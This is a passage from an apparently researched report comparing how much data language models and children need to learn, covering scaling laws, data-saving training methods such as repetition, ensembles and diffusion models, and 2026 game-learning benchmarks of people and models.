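Here *t* is the child's age, a₀ is a reference age, H is a fixed number of waking hours and ξ is how efficiently that child learns at the start. If the exponent κ were 1, each exposure to a word would add the same amount to the child's learning. Frank's estimates of κ for children range from 10.6 to 13.3. At those values, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds that the child says the word by between about 1,500 and 10,000. A model with κ fixed at 1 fits the data badly and predicts that children would not learn many of their early words until adolescence.

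For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. He estimated κ for each word in two ways. First, he tracked a single model as it trained repeatedly on the same text. Second, he trained separate models to completion on increasingly large samples, starting at half a million words. Both methods gave values of around 1.

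The result fits the scaling laws for much larger models. In Hoffmann's formula, 1 per cent more text removes about 0.28 per cent of the error that comes from limited text, whether the model has read a billion tokens or a trillion. But when Frank converted children's vocabularies to a comparable measure, the children's proportional gains rose with experience.

Rising returns of this kind could save far more data than the methods in the BabyLM Challenge. Those methods are easiest to describe as multiplying the effective amount of text by a constant *a*, but a method that learned faster as it went would change the exponent. Suppose the exponent in Hoffmann's formula doubled from 0.28 to 0.56 and nothing else changed. Reaching the data term that Chinchilla reached with 1.4 trillion tokens would then take only about 1.2 million. No real method would leave everything else unchanged, but the calculation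 shows why a small change in the exponent would matter so much. Nobody has produced such a change by imitating children, and Frank notes that ordering the training text by age or simplicity doesn't help.

Frank changed nothing in the children's lives, so he cannot tell how much of the acceleration comes from maturation and how much from already knowing more words. The exponent for children also describes growth with age, whereas the one for GPT-2 describes growth with the amount of text. Frank relied on parents' reports of what their children say, so a child who becomes more talkative may appear to have learned more words. The comparison covers only small GPT-2 models. Larger models can learn a new word from their prompt, but only after training on vastly more language than any child has heard.

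### What video adds

Children can see many of the things that people talk about, which might explain why they need so few words. The BabyLM Challenge has so far given this idea little support. In 2024 and 2025 it had a separate track for models that learned from pictures and text, and no entry beat the organisers' baselines. This is weak evidence against learning from pictures, because the organisers supplied the pictures in a processed form that may have held the models back. In another track, models that learned from a larger model's feedback did no better than those in the text-only Strict track. Choshen and colleagues have since merged both tracks into the text tracks, partly because so few teams entered.

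Video from cameras worn by children has given better results for one kind of knowledge, the names of visible objects. A 2024 study by Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on about 60 hours of video from a single child, less than a week of waking time. The model learned to match words to objects, including objects in photographs unlike anything in the video. Training adjusted its representations of images and words so that those that occurred together became more alike.

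Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, applied the method to 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. They tested whether the model could pick the picture that matched a word from four choices, using 60 common objects. The best model was right 81.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But its vision system had already been trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. When the vision system was trained only on the children's video, the score was far lower at every amount of data.

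A system that can already see well can therefore learn to connect names with objects from children's video, but current methods cannot learn to see well from that video alone. Infants may inherit part of that ability or have a better way of learning it. Either way, a model that needs 1.7 billion images before it can learn the word "ball" from a family's conversation is not sample-efficient overall.

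Most of what people said did not help in learning the names of objects. Frank and colleagues used a commercial AI model to label the data and found that only about a tenth of the recorded moments paired an utterance with something visible that it referred to. Training on these moments alone raised the best score to 88.8 per cent, and removing them from the full collection lowered the score sharply. The model did better with less data because the labelling had picked out the useful moments. A child may pick them out by following a parent's gaze or pointing finger, though the study did not test this.

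The model's learning curve also had a different shape from children's. At 4,000 waking hours a year, 2,441 hours is about seven months of experience. One-year-olds have had more than that, but they recognise few of the objects the model could name. Children's knowledge then rises much more steeply than the model's, as Frank's account of accelerating returns would predict. On a harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored only 48 per cent, partly because many of the words were never in the recordings.

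### Which human standard these models meet

No model in these experiments has the language ability of a five-year-old, although some have come close at judging grammar. Given 100 million words, the better ones choose the grammatical sentence in about four of every five BLiMP pairs. In a study described by Charpentier and colleagues, models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at detecting when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant. The 2025 models began to improve at forming the past tense of invented verbs as people do only after 10 million to 50 million words of training.

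These models are further from matching an adult's speed at learning a new skill. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to give models the GLUE tasks as instructions in a prompt instead of training them on labelled examples, but found that the models had seen too little text for robust in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism that lets a model continue a pattern from its prompt appeared only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens. The organisers' GPT-BERT baseline for the Strict track is trained on only about 1.6 billion, including repeats. It therefore needs up to 10,000 examples for a task that an adult could do after reading a sentence of instructions. Choshen and colleagues still listed this as unsolved in 2026.

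These models lack the general competence of an educated adult, since even the best of them do little better than guessing on questions about everyday situations. This limits what the BabyLM results imply for anyone who controls text. Rights holders could never keep 100 million words from a determined developer, but so far a developer with only that much text could not build a model that competes with ChatGPT or Claude.

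The competition is a poor guide to what a wealthy developer could do with the same text. Training the GPT-BERT baseline takes about 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is a hundred-millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked US executive order. In 2024, when teams could repeat their text without limit, those that used more computation generally scored higher. After the organisers capped repetition in 2025, that relationship largely disappeared in the Strict and Strict-Small tracks.

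## How far training methods have cut the need for data

Developers can replace some of their training text with computation, for example by training a larger model or repeating the same text many times. They have good reason to do so, because estimates cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the text on the web grows by about 3 per cent a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. In experiments with 100 million to 200 million tokens, the best methods have cut the need for text by a factor of roughly 4 to 13, depending on the baseline. People learn from thousands of times less language than leading models, so these savings close only a small part of the gap.

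### What a larger model can save

Larger models learn more from each token, so a developer could save text by making the model enormous. Hoffmann's scaling law puts a limit on this saving. Its general form is:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the unpredictability of text, the second term is the error from having only N parameters, and the third is the error from having only D tokens. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute, 6ND, and divides it between parameters and tokens in the way that gives the lowest loss. At that point, shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer changes the loss, which means that:

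αA / N^α = βB / D^β

The parameter error is therefore β/α times the data error, and together they come to (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no parameter error. If it trains on D′ tokens, its only avoidable error is B/D′^β. It matches the first model when the two amounts are equal, so:

D / D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann's values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the ratio is about 8.5, so even a model with infinitely many parameters would need more than a tenth of the text.

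In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this calculation, with the figure rounded to ten, to answer the argument that models only need to grow to the size of a brain. He estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters and that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, 20 times as many. By Hoffmann's formula, a compute-optimal model with 20 times as many parameters could reach the same loss with about 4.5 times less text, but would take about 4.4 times as much compute to train.

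The result depends little on the exact constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed Hoffmann's data from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their estimates, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give a 7.1-fold saving.

How much data can be saved depends heavily on the starting point. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers rarely train the models they release at the compute-optimal ratio of text to model size. By Hoffmann's formula, about two thirds of the avoidable error in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 comes from its small size. By the same formula, an infinitely large model could match it with about 55 times less text, or 270 billion tokens, which is still more than 1,000 times what an adult has heard and read.

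These calculations extrapolate the law far beyond the experiments behind it. Hoffmann's models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly for the five models with the fewest tokens per parameter, and an infinitely large model is a much more extreme case. Those five did worse than other models with similar compute, so the true saving from size alone may be smaller than 8.5. The formula also treats the two kinds of error as independent. *Skaling* (2026) tested a law in which model size and data interact, and that law usually predicted the results of larger training runs better.

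Bryant (2026) objects in *Practical Scaling Laws* on different grounds. Hoffmann's formula does not distinguish repeated tokens from new ones, and it can't represent overfitting, in which a model memorises details of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. The factor of 8.5 is therefore an estimate for one strategy, training a bigger model on its text once, and is of little use for judging other ways of saving data.

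### Reading the same text many times

In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that four passes over a collection of text were almost as useful as one pass over four times as much. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the formula they used for the effective amount of data:

D_eff = U · (1 + R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

Muennighoff estimated R\*, which measures how slowly repeated text loses its value in training, at about 15. At that value, four passes over a text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times as much. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much, but the compute required rises in direct proportion to the number of passes.

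Real models do worse than this formula predicts when they are trained on the same text many times. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's group left out most of the training runs that overfitted. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 16 passes over the text and added an overfitting penalty to Hoffmann's law. In its simplest version, the penalty is a constant times R · N/U, so it grows with repetition and model size and shrinks as the amount of distinct text increases. In the fuller version, each extra pass does more harm than the one before.

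The new law changes how a developer should divide a given amount of compute between model size and passes over the data. For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the best choice under Hoffmann's law is a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes, while under the new law it is 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models. The one sized by their law had a perplexity of 17.7, against 20.4 for the other. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

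Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models on 10 million to 100 million tokens and found that the loss was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes through the data, then rose. Larger models reached their lowest loss sooner. To get more from the same text, a developer has to prevent overfitting.

### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

The usual remedy for overfitting is regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training text. One common form, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and adds almost no computation. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent.

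Kim and colleagues wanted to know how good a model a developer could train with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. They began with the standard recipe, choosing the best model size and number of passes but leaving weight decay at its usual value. Its best loss was 3.75. They then tuned weight decay as well and found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, the loss kept falling as models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It followed a simple curve, where N is in billions:

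L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

By this estimate, an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, and the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to match it. To match the largest model actually trained, the standard recipe would need 2.09 times as much text.

Kim and colleagues next built ensembles, averaging the predictions of equal-sized models that had started from different random parameters and been trained on the text in different orders. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 estimated for a single infinitely large model. For an infinite number of infinitely large models, they estimated a loss of 3.17. Their best-known result, that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well, is based on that estimate. For the best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, the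 figure was 3.75 times.

Patel estimates that an adult has taken in 200 million tokens of language. By Kim's figures, a model trained on that much text with unlimited computation would learn about as much as a model trained with the standard recipe learns from a billion tokens.

Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why ensembles help and where they stop helping. For K models trained on the same data, the expected error is:

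shared error + (error of one model − shared error) / K

Averaging the outputs of several models, known as an ensemble, cancels the mistakes that come from each model's random starting point, because those differ between models. It doesn't remove the mistakes that come from limited data, which all the models share. In an experiment with equal compute, an ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than a single model twice as wide.

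Their theory describes a simplified learner that learns only how much weight to give each of a fixed set of random features. As compute grows, it is best to increase the number of models at least as fast as the training time per model, and the loss then approaches a floor that only more data can lower. How quickly more data lowers the floor depends on how well the features suit the task. If something similar is true of brains, a good set of inherited features could let a child learn from much less experience, and averaging more models would not give a language model the same benefit. However, real language models learn their own features, so their floor can't be calculated from this theory.

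Kim and colleagues also tested their methods on specialised text by further training a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for one model trained in the ordinary way on the full 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. About half of the improvement over ordinary training on 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repeated passes, which any developer could use without an ensemble. The reduction applies only to the mathematical text, because Llama 3.2 had already been trained on a very large collection of general text.

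### Distilling an ensemble into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one. Kim and colleagues avoided this by distilling the ensemble into a single model. They used eight 300-million-parameter models jointly to generate new text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the new model's was 3.36, while the best single model of that size trained without distillation reached 3.57. The new model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement over that single model. A developer still has to train all eight models, generate the text and train the ninth, but afterwards runs only one.

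A model can even outperform a teacher of the same size. In the same experiments, a 300-million-parameter student trained with text generated by its teacher roughly matched the limit of 3.43 estimated for an infinitely large regularised model. One explanation cited by Kim and colleagues is that the student combines its teacher's solution with the one it would have found itself, much as a small ensemble would. All the information in the generated text came from the original 200 million tokens, so the method does reduce the need for data.

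### Hundreds of passes

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, reduced the compute needed to train an ensemble by taking many members from the same training run. They divided training into cycles of two passes over the data. In each cycle, they raised the learning rate (how far each step changes the parameters), gradually lowered it, and then saved a copy of the model. The high rate pushes the model away from its previous solution, so the copies differ. After the first eight cycles, they also trained each new copy to match the previous copy's predictions.

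Finally, they used a small amount of held-back text to decide how much weight to give each copy. Only two of the eight copies that scored best individually were in the best combination of eight. Some weaker copies were more useful than stronger ones because they made different mistakes from the rest.

Mandal and colleagues trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. After 960 passes in total, their ensemble matched the loss that a reference series of ordinary models reached with 1.29 billion tokens, or 12.9 times as much data. Its average accuracy on three tests of simple science and everyday physical reasoning matched that of the reference series at 1.6 billion tokens, or 16 times as much data. The 16-fold figure is less certain, because a change of one percentage point in accuracy would move it to about 13 or 19.

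These figures look much better than Kim's 5.17, but they are measured against a reference series that is easier to beat than Kim's baseline. After one ordinary pass over its 100 million tokens, the 1.8-billion-parameter model already matched the reference series trained on about 230 million, and after four passes it matched the series trained on 400 million. The saving of 12.9 therefore partly reflects a better training set-up and plain repetition, whereas Kim's standard recipe already repeated its text. A conventional ensemble of eight models, trained for 256 passes in total, reached about 10 on the same scale. The main advantage of q0 is that it matched this ensemble after only 56 passes. Increasing q0's training from 256 passes to 960 nearly quadrupled the compute but raised the saving only from 12.0 to 12.9.

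### Diffusion models

A diffusion language model trains by hiding a random share of the tokens in a passage and predicting them from the words on both sides, much as in BERT-style training, instead of predicting the next token. The hidden tokens change on each pass over the text, so the model gets a somewhat different exercise each time.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary (autoregressive) models on 25 million to 100 million tokens. On 100 million tokens, the ordinary models did best after 50 passes through the data and the diffusion models after 500. They estimated R\* at about 500 for diffusion models, compared with Muennighoff's estimate of 15 for ordinary models. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that a diffusion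 model trained on 500 million distinct tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion, at least a threefold saving in data.

Diffusion models need more computation than ordinary models, both in training and in use. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite studies in which diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much training compute to reach the same loss in a single pass over the data. Ordinary models remain the better choice when text is plentiful.

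Ni and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 passes. On coding tests it matched leading ordinary models that had trained on trillions of distinct tokens. It used less than a hundredth as much distinct data, but those models differed from it in many other ways, and writing Python is a narrow skill. A diffusion model trained on web text learned general knowledge much more slowly. After 480 passes over a billion tokens, it scored 33 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

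Researchers disagree about whether diffusion itself produces the benefit. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of it to randomly hiding tokens and reports that ordinary models did as well or better with similar random disruption and weight decay. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise helped ordinary models, but not enough to match diffusion models. Prabhudesai's comparison probably overstates the advantage of diffusion, because its ordinary models used a weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues found to be far too low for repeated text.

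### Synthetic data

Developers can also train on text written by another model. If that model is stronger, this saves less data than it appears to, as in Edman and Fraser's BabyLM entry. The text contains facts and clear explanations that the stronger model extracted from its own training data. If a developer trains a model on a billion tokens written by a system that learned from 15 trillion, a fair count of the data behind the new model would include all 15 trillion.

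Anyone comparing the learning ability of models and children has to count the hidden data, but for controlling access to data, it matters that the second developer never had to obtain the 15 trillion tokens. A publisher who withholds its archive from that developer achieves little if the stronger model has already learned from it. Control passes to whoever can restrict the stronger model's outputs, which companies already try to do when rivals distil their models.

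Some synthetic data can be produced without a large body of human text. In pre-pretraining, a model trains on patterns generated by simple programs, such as artificial languages with strict grammars, before it trains on natural text. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) lists pre-pretraining among the methods that might turn more compute into better performance.

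Patel describes reinforcement learning as another way of generating data, because the model learns from its own successful attempts at a task. A checker identifies those attempts, which gives the model information that nobody had to write out as an example. However, the model must already have some chance of succeeding, which comes from its earlier training data.

### The price in computation

The table compares the compute used in four of these experiments. The last column divides each figure by the compute needed for a single pass over the same text with a model of the size Hoffmann would recommend, about one parameter per 20 tokens. The compute figures assume six operations per parameter per token, and the figure for Kim's ensemble also assumes 16 passes per model, as the group's tuning rule implies.

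| Experiment | Distinct tokens | Data saving | Compared with | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of one compute-optimal pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one regularised model | 200 million | 2.09 | Standard recipe with repeated text | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1,100 |
| Kim and colleagues, five models | 200 million | 3.75 | Standard recipe with repeated text | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 11,000 |
| Ni and colleagues, diffusion model | 500 million | At least 3 | Ordinary model of the same size | 5.8 × 10²⁰ | 7,700 |
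| Mandal and colleagues, 960 passes | 100 million | 12.9 | Reference series of ordinary models | At least 10²¹ | At least 350,000 |

The figure for Mandal and colleagues is a minimum because their model runs ten of its 30 layers five times whenever it processes text, which roughly doubles the computation.

These multiples are very large, but the total compute is small by the standards of leading developers. Even 10²¹ operations is a hundred-thousandth of 10²⁶, the compute threshold in the revoked US executive order. A wealthy developer could easily afford to run any of these methods on as much language as a person encounters in a lifetime, or on a small specialised collection.

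Applying these methods to the text used for leading models would be much harder. Baron and colleagues trained models on 25 million to 400 million tokens and worked out how best to divide compute among model size, passes and ensemble members. With 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations, and its loss rose with more compute. Their own recipe was still improving at 10²⁰ operations, where its loss was below 3.20. They found that training a second model becomes worthwhile when compute exceeds about 14,000 · U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of tokens in the dataset, so each doubling of the text multiplies this threshold by 3.7. The threshold is about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations for 100 million tokens. For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion, it would be about 1.7 × 10²⁷, or nearly 3,000 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. That extrapolation goes to a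 dataset thousands of times larger than any they tested, but it shows why ensembles are more attractive when text is very scarce.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) points out that getting the best possible result from a small collection can also take a long time, because it can require a very long series of training steps that must run one after another. Buying more chips does not remove that delay. The models in an ensemble can train at the same time, which is another reason to prefer several models to one that trains for longer.

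In Bryant's model, Hoffmann's recommendations are right when data is free, but as data becomes more expensive, the best plan shifts towards training on smaller datasets and making more passes over them. When rights holders raise their prices, they therefore encourage developers to use more compute in place of text, where compute can replace it. Developers with few chips can replace less text this way, so these methods help them less.

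### How much of the gap remains

These savings may not multiply together. If they did, a factor of 8.5 for an infinitely large model, 4 for repeated passes, 5.17 from Kim's group, 12.9 from q0 and 3 for diffusion would come to about 6,800, close to the 7,000-fold gap between Chinchilla's training text and Patel's estimate for an adult.

Multiplying the savings together counts some of them several times. Kim's figure of 5.17 assumes infinitely large models, strong weight decay and repeated text, and q0 uses a large model, heavy regularisation, repetition and an ensemble. Diffusion models seem to gain much the same protection against overfitting that ordinary models get from regularisation. A second method can't remove an error that the first has already removed. The savings are also measured against different baselines, so they couldn't simply be multiplied even if the methods worked independently.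 Researchers can find the combined effect only by testing the methods together.

A more reasonable, though still generous, estimate multiplies Kim's 5.17 by four for the repetition already included in the standard recipe, giving about 20. That would cut the gap between Chinchilla and an adult from a factor of 7,000 to 350, and the gap for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens from 150,000 to 7,500. Using q0's 12.9 in place of 20 leaves gaps of about 540 and 12,000. Counting what people see and touch would narrow the gaps further, but the methods themselves have narrowed them only by a factor of about 10 to 20.

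Savings measured on a few hundred million tokens may not hold for trillions. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the results of each recipe. Loss fell with added text at nearly the same rate for all three, with exponents between 0.23 and 0.24. If that pattern continues, the fivefold saving would hold at any scale, which would be valuable to a company running out of text, but these methods would only multiply the effective amount of data by a constant, without changing the exponent. In Frank's analysis, children's word learning speeds up with experience, and none of these methods has produced a similar acceleration. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from current models, and Kim's nearly identical exponents are consistent with that view.

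## How much data trained models need for a new skill, and whether the gap will close

Developers teach models many professional skills after pretraining, and each can require many demonstrations and practice tasks made for the purpose. Yet in tests from 2026, the best models learned short, unfamiliar games with no more practice than a typical person needed. No known method gives a model the general competence of an educated adult using only as much data as a person takes in. In one detailed forecast, AI systems find such a method themselves.

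### Demonstrations and practice tasks

Post-training for a new skill often starts with demonstrations. An expert completes a task, explaining each step, and the model learns to predict the expert's work token by token, as it does in pretraining. Developers then add practice tasks that a program can mark, for example by running tests on the model's code. For tasks that a program can't mark, experts write a rubric listing what a good answer contains, and another model can use it to mark the answers.

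GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, compares a model's many attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, its advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. If every attempt fails, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. In 100 attempts, a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, but a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts has only a 0.1 per cent chance. Developers therefore need demonstrations first. A pass or fail mark also carries at most one bit of information, even for an answer of several thousand tokens, whereas a human teacher can point to the line that went wrong.

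In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that at least hundreds of experts have to make such material specially for each skill. The data companies Mercor and Surge advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to write market research. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, which researches advanced AI, mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Robotics has the same problem. Patel writes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to perform complex, open-ended tasks.

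These purchases show how much data developers find worth buying, which may be more than a model needs. Patel himself explains that developers can afford waste because they train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. The number of attempts is also a poor measure of dependence on outside data. A thousand attempts at one task take a lot of computation, but the developer needs only one task and a way of marking it. The hundreds of experts are stronger evidence of dependence, because they supply knowledge the developer does not have.

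### Learning from a prompt or from imagined practice

A pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation once. This in-context learning makes the model sample-efficient only if its pretraining data is left out of the count. A company building a model from scratch still needs the trillions of tokens that made this ability possible, while someone who downloads an open-weight model needs only the documentation. In-context learning therefore does little to weaken control over bulk text, but it can greatly reduce the amount of specialised data a user has to find.

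A model loses what it learned from a prompt unless another program saves the text and supplies it again. Forethought describes this in-context learning as already much more sample-efficient than training from scratch, but still seriously flawed.

Game-playing systems offer an older example of fast learning. EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, played 26 Atari games for about two hours each, roughly as long as the human testers had practised. It learns to predict the effects of its moves, so it can test moves without playing them. It also reuses its earlier games for further training. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human testers score 1, its median score was 1.29. But it beat the human score in only 15 of the 26 games, and it did very badly in some that required long exploration. In *Private Eye* it scored 100 points, against about 70,000 for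 a person.

Most reinforcement learning is far less sample-efficient. *Learning to Play* (2026) concludes that current methods still need a very large number of samples for each new task. It also notes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and other board games, surpassed human champions after days of training, while the champions had practised for years. But AlphaZero used far more experience than they did. It played about 40 million games against itself, which would take a person 11,000 years at ten games a day. Because self-play needs no outside data beyond the rules, AlphaZero could learn this inefficiently without depending on anyone who held data.

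### Equal practice for people and models

Several studies in 2026 gave people and models the same unfamiliar games. *Reason to Play* (Csaba, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 32 people who had learned simple video games in a brain scanner. The players saw coloured shapes and had to work out what each one did. Eight open-weight reasoning models received the same information as text, along with general hints about such games.

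On the levels they won, most of the models needed about as many moves as people did to win for the first time. EfficientZero V2 and another conventional reinforcement learning system needed orders of magnitude more experience. But the eight models solved only 11 to 65 per cent of levels, compared with 75 per cent for people. People also made better use of what they had learned. Their median win on a level they had already beaten took 32 moves, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route even after describing a shorter one.

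Stronger models soon did much better on a similar test, ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March. It consists of games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Leading models at the time scored below 1 per cent, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5. Later in the year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average.

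The human baseline is demanding because it is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, and many did not. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests on 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game. At least two people beat each game, but only 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 publicly released games succeeded. Astra therefore learned these games better than a typical member of the public.

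But as The Decoder points out, the test counts actions in the game and ignores any reasoning between them, so equal practice did not mean equal reasoning. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $18,800, while the people received roughly $13 for each game they attempted. Astra's results also depended on memory. Its best score was 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and close to 100 per cent when the surrounding software also preserved its hidden reasoning. Developers may also have trained their models on the public games or on imitations of them, in which case part of the improvement came from more data on the kind of skill being tested.

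*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests learning over repeated attempts, using 20 text games written for it with hidden and sometimes perverse rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work does not. Models and college students played each game five or ten times, with 21 to 30 students per game. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so they could learn only from their records of earlier attempts. Claude Code and OpenCode, in the table below, are programs that manage those records and let a model run commands. Scores are normalised, and the gain compares the last few attempts with the first few.

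| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory of earlier attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

The leading models improved more than twice as much as the average student, who is a better standard for ordinary human learning than the best students. Li and colleagues emphasise that the best students reached higher scores than any model, but they selected those students afterwards for having the highest scores among more than 20 in each game. Best scores alone would be a misleading measure of learning, because Opus 5's best score beat the average student's even when the model remembered nothing between attempts.

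The students may not have tried equally hard throughout. In a game about working out a hidden formula, two of the top players almost stopped running tests after the first few attempts. The models could also write programs to search for the formula, and the students could not. After a setback, though, the top three students in each game were more likely than the models to reach a new personal best on the next attempt. Some models also learned more slowly when the characters or layout changed but the rules did not. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell by more than half, while Opus 5's fell by about a seventh.

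*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer human advantage in three strategy games, including a small version of Othello. Beginners at Othello tend to choose the move that flips the most discs, which often leaves them with fewer good moves later. With practice, people shifted fairly steadily towards moves with better long-term prospects. AI agents designed to learn from their own experience made erratic gains that often disappeared. These agents may have had less to learn, since Othello strategy is widely available in text, but that would not explain why they lost their gains.

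The best models thus learn a new skill about as fast as an adult, at least in small worlds with fixed rules and quick feedback. None of these studies tested a skill that takes months to learn, such as managing a building site or running a laboratory. Patel's argument remains stronger for that kind of work.

### Counting earlier experience

People bring a lifetime of experience to these games, and much of their apparent efficiency may come from it. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested this by altering a simple platform game. When they disguised the ladders, monsters and other objects, people took more than 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. The disguises made little difference to a reinforcement learning agent, which had no prior knowledge of the objects. On this view, a teenager learning to drive already has years of relevant experience, so it is fairer to compare the teenager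 with a pretrained model.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's few dozen hours of driving lessons with everything a self-driving system has been trained on. But he argues that no existing general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive competently in 30 hours, even if it were first given 18 years' worth of videos, books and virtual worlds. If that were possible, he says, someone would already have done it, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

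One reply is that such a model might be too big for a car. The computer in recent Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, and the brain has around 3,000 times as many synapses. Small models need more data, so some of the gap in driving may come from hardware. Byrnes doesn't think this explains the absence of such a system. His argument is persuasive because it holds experience constant, although no one appears to have run the full experiment. Earlier experience probably explains much of the difference in the most dramatic comparisons, but not the whole gap.

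Byrnes also thinks imagined practice should count when comparing AI with people. If AlphaZero could have learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the other 40 million, he would still regard the 40 million as important. But he agrees that imagined practice is useful to someone with plenty of computing power and little data. That is the case that matters for control over data, because a laboratory cannot withhold experience that a developer's own model can generate.

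### Forethought's forecast

Forethought expects models to remain less sample-efficient than people until AI can do AI research about as well as people can. It calls this point parity and defines it as when a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, if the researchers used no AI developed after 2020. An AI system could reach parity without matching people at everything, because working faster, knowing more and running as many copies could make up for learning less from each example.

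After parity, Forethought expects a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms and training data faster and faster while the supply of chips grows slowly. Researchers can run more experiments without more data by reusing the same dataset. Eventually, the systems would design a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a person. Companies could then use it to teach AI most jobs from modest amounts of real-world data.

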